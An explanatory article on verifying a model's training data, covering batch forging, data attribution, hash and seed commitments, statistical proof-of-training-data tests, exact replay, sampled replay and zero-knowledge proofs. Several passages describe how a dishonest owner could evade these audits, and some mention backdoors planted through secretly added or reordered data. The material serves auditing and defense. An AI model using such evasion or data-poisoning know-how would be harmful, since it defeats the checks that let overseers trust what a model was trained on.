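Data attribution means identifying the training examples responsible for something a model does. In 2021, Thudi and colleagues argued that forging makes this ill-defined too, because different batches can produce the same update. If other data would have had the same effect, they see no basis for blaming a failure on the data the owner used, unless the rules of training exclude forging.

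In the straight-line model from earlier, the first step lowers w by 0.1. If the trainer used batch A, the example (2, 1) accounts for the whole change. If the trainer used batch B, the example (1.5, 0.5) accounts for three quarters of it and (0.5, −0.5) for the rest. We can't tell from the parameters alone which explanation is right, but we can from a trustworthy record of the batch, because each example in it contributes its own gradient times η/b, whether or not another batch would have produced the same update.

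Attribution often concerns a different question, which is how the model would have behaved without a certain example. The answer is less informative when the training data contains similar examples. Suppose a model calls foxes dogs because its training data includes a hundred nearly identical fox photos labelled "dog". Removing any one of them changes almost nothing, but removing all of them might fix the error, so it is more useful to ask about the whole group. Membership inference may have the same limitation. Kong and colleagues cite concurrent research arguing that membership tests can detect that a model has memorised a group of similar examples, but can't reliably identify which of them were in the training data.

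Thudi and colleagues also use forging to dispute the idea that biased data is the only source of unfairness in a model. They argue that if a different dataset could have produced the same model, the contents of the data can't be the whole explanation. Shumailov and colleagues' experiments on data order support this conclusion more directly. Regrouping the same images was enough to ruin a classifier, so examining only the contents of the dataset would not have revealed the cause.

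## What kind of training record would rule substitution out?

A forger looks at a recorded update and then picks a batch to match it. A record can prevent this by fixing every batch before anyone knows the update, which means fixing both the dataset and the rule that picks batches from it. The record should also fix the arithmetic of each step, because a checker who tolerates errors can't be sure the owner trained on exactly the batch the rule picked.

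### Choosing the batches in advance

An owner can commit to a dataset by publishing its cryptographic hash, because finding a different dataset with the same hash is practically impossible. The owner can also commit to the batches by publishing a random seed, a number that a public program uses to generate the random-looking choices that select each batch.

Suppose the dataset for the straight-line model consists of the four examples in batches A and B. Before training, the owner publishes the dataset's hash, the seed 7, and the program that turns the seed and the step number into a batch. For step 1, the program picks batch A. Batch B would move the model to exactly the same parameters, but the owner can't list it in the log, because anyone can run the program and see that it picks A. The owner can't drop an example from the dataset either, because the hash would no longer match.

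This doesn't stop an owner who planned the deception before publishing. The starting parameters are known before training, so the owner could notice that batches A and B produce nearly identical updates there, publish a dataset and seed that select B for step 1, and then train on A. The owner could also list a slightly edited copy of a photo in place of the original, or try many seeds and publish the most convenient one. The hash also has to be published before training begins, and outsiders can't easily tell when training began.

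A signature doesn't solve these problems, because it shows only that the record hasn't changed since the trainer signed it. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes a hash tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one remains. The trainer puts the data, the batch indices and the training procedure into the tree and signs the final hash. The paper argues that the trainer then can't give false information about the data, because training is deterministic. But if a substitute batch gives the same checkpoint, the trainer can sign a record that lists the substitute.

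### Deriving the order from the data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, reduce the problem of dates by calculating the seed from the dataset. They use the term "proof of training data" for any protocol that lets a trainer convince a checker which data produced a model. In theirs, the trainer hashes each example, joins the hashes to a freely chosen 32-bit number, and hashes the result:

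$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

Here H is the hash function, the dᵢ are the examples, and ∘ joins them end to end. Public programs turn the seed s into the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one example produces an unrelated seed.

An owner who deletes x\* from the dataset after training therefore has a much harder task. The recorded starting parameters no longer match the seed, which a checker would notice immediately. Every batch in the log also changes, not only the 200 that contained x\*. Even if a random batch had a 99% chance of passing at each step, independently of the others, the chance of passing all 78,000 steps of the earlier 200-epoch run would be about 10⁻³⁴⁰, and the owner can try only about four billion values of the 32-bit number.

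That number lets trainers repeat an experiment with different seeds, but it also gives them some control over the order of the examples. In a run of 18,000 steps, it has enough possible values for a trainer to put two chosen examples into chosen batches, but probably not three. The checker could remove this control by supplying the number after the trainer has committed to the dataset.

Replaying the whole run would take as much compute as training, so Choi and colleagues add a test that takes less. It relies on the fact that language models briefly fit the data they have just seen better than other data. For each example, the checker measures how much more the loss fell between two checkpoints than it did on held-out data. If the log is accurate, this difference should be largest in the segment where the log places the example. If the log gives the wrong order, only about half of a segment's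 examples should exceed the median for the whole dataset, and the probability that at least 65 out of 100 would do so is about 0.2%.

The same measurement can reveal data that the trainer claimed to use but skipped. Skipped examples behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should fall below the 10th percentile of held-out improvements. If only 2% of a segment's examples fall that low, the trainer skipped at most about 20% of the segment.

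Choi and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens (word fragments). They skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the data in a segment, and a test on 1% of the data could distinguish even the 5% omission from honest training. In the published Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to one billion parameters, the effect was clearer in the larger models and weakened towards the end of training in the smallest. The new tests required about 1.3% as much computation as the training itself.

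Secretly added data is harder to detect, because the checker doesn't know which examples to test. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more data from the same source to one segment, or 5% more from a different source, the parameters moved noticeably further than usual. A checker could then replay the suspicious segment. They acknowledge that small additions escape detection, so their protocol can't yet detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist in advance. The checker needs access to confidential data, code and parameters.

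The protocol therefore makes it hard for an owner who declared x\* to remove it after training, but it does much less to stop an owner who planned from the start to leave x\* out of the declared dataset and train on it in secret.

### Making every step exact

Secret additions are possible partly because the checker allows for hardware noise. Suppose the rule picks a batch without x\*, and the owner replaces one of its examples with x\*. In low precision, the resulting checkpoint may be close enough to pass. A checker that requires identical bits would accept only the exact checkpoint that the declared batch produces. Both Choi and colleagues and Srivastava and colleagues also point out that researchers have defeated recomputation checks in experiments.

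In Srivastava and colleagues' controlled-rounding method, the auditor reproduces the trainer's results bit for bit by copying the trainer's recorded rounding choices. Each party also builds a hash tree from its checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, the parties compare hashes further down the tree, halving the range each time. About 17 comparisons are enough to find the first disagreement among 78,000 checkpoints. A judge can then settle the dispute by redoing only that part of the training.

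Training with the method took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For ResNet-50, the compressed rounding log took at least 91 MB per step, or about 7 terabytes for the full 100-epoch run. The auditor needed only about 25 of the recorded rounding choices at each step, but the trainer couldn't predict which ones. A dishonest trainer could record false choices, but each would change a value only by a rounding error, which is probably far too little to hide a different batch.

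Srivastava and colleagues had in mind a client who supplies the data and pays someone else to train the model. If only the model's owner has the data, the training record needs a commitment to the dataset and the batch order as well as exact arithmetic.

Newer systems avoid the rounding log, which Badash and colleagues criticise for the amount of storage it needs. Rhyner and colleagues found that CertiSum's exact 4-bit training could be up to 1.24 times as fast as 16-bit training. Exact replay therefore doesn't have to make training slower than it is with the 16-bit arithmetic that many trainers use.

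OPEN-1B combines exact arithmetic with a fixed rule for the batches. A seed and a list of the data files determine which documents the model trains on and in what order, however many GPUs the trainer uses. Donaghy and colleagues also hashed the complete training state at every step, which added about six seconds per step. With hashing on, 48 GPUs processed about 169,000 tokens per second, or 15% of the speed of optimised ordinary training on the same machines.

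The run had about 85,000 steps, too many for one person to replay on a home computer, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to certify a few steps each. If the volunteers covered every step, they would establish that the declared data, seed and settings produce exactly this model. Undeclared data could then have affected the model only by influencing the developers' choice of those inputs.

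### Checking a sample during training

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) move the checking to the trainer's own machine. At each step, a program records a hash of the batch, along with fingerprints of the parameters and optimizer state before and after the update. It adds these to a signed chain in which every record depends on the previous one. The program also replays a random sample of steps, about 1% in the experiments.

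If x\* was secretly used in 200 steps, a random 1% sample of steps would include at least one of them about 87% of the time. If it was used in only one step, the chance would be 1%. This matters for large language models, which are often trained on most of their text only once or a few times.

The system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% for a model with two billion parameters. In Liu and Sharma's tests, it almost always detected added data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. Choi and colleagues' statistical test did not reliably detect such additions.

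The low overhead depends on a trusted component. Part of the checking program is deliberately hard to read or alter, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't tamper with it, although the trainer controls the machine it runs on. The chain also records whichever batches the trainer supplies, so a trainer could choose genuine examples whose update imitates that of data outside the record, as Shumailov and colleagues did in their backdoor experiment, and the replays would not reveal it.

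### Proving the training without revealing the data

Replaying a step requires access to the batch, which may contain private or valuable data. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the trainer commits to a dataset and a model, and proves to a checker, without revealing the data, that running a stated algorithm on the dataset produced the model. These proofs usually use whole-number arithmetic, so the checker doesn't need a tolerance for rounding errors.

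The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) credits Garg and colleagues with formulating this kind of proof. Their 2023 system handled logistic regression. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to deep networks. The survey also describes ZkAudit, whose proof connects the committed dataset to the model and lets auditors later request the result of any function of the dataset or model. One such function could report whether x\* is in the dataset.

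The time needed to produce a proof has been the main obstacle. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) saves much of this time by proving how well a finished model performs instead of how the trainer produced it. The table compares these systems, using Srivastava and colleagues' figures for the 2023 system.

| System | What the proof covers | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | One pass over 262,144 examples | Logistic regression, 1,024 features | At least 72 seconds, including training |
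| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | One step with a batch of 16 | Image classifier, about 10 million parameters | 15 or 22 minutes |
| A 2025 system cited by Liu and Sharma | One update | 10 million parameters | Under a second |
| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's score | Language model, 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations |

The 2024 system takes 15 minutes to prove one training step according to Liang and colleagues, and 22 minutes according to Srivastava and colleagues. At either speed, proving 78,000 steps one after another would take more than two years. At one second per step, it would take less than a day, but Liu and Sharma still consider such methods too slow for practical use. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang are more optimistic in their June 2026 paper, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

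The quick proofs in *zkLLMPoT* don't rule out substitution, because they don't cover the training data or any of the training steps. The trainer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the trainer proves the model's score on it. An auditor could use this to learn the loss on x\* without seeing the model, which would help with a membership test, but a low loss would only suggest that the trainer used x\*.

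A proof that covers every training step may still let the trainer choose the batches, unless the stated algorithm includes the rule for picking them. In the public mode of *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a published seed and the step number fully determine the random choices. In its private mode, the trainer keeps the seed secret, so the protocol must also prevent the trainer from trying several seeds and keeping the best.

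Developers may not want to describe the algorithm so precisely. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that these proofs hide the data but not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

### Where the data came from

A correct proof shows that a computation used certain data, but it doesn't show where the data came from or why the trainer chose it. Thudi and colleagues raised this problem in their original forging paper. An owner who knows the original updates could find substitute batches and then run a verified computation on them. The proof would be correct even though the owner used x\* to choose the substitutes.

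They add that preventing changes to a log wouldn't help, because the owner could create a new one. Allowing only one training run might work but would be hard to enforce. They suggest restricting where training data may come from and leave the details to future work.

For example, a bank could publish a commitment to the customer records it has approved for training, and the trainer could prove that every training example is one of them. This would rule out invented records. But if the trainer may use any subset of the approved records, the trainer could still leave out x\* and pick others with a similar effect on the model. To prevent that, the bank would have to specify the whole dataset, and someone other than the trainer would have to choose the seed.
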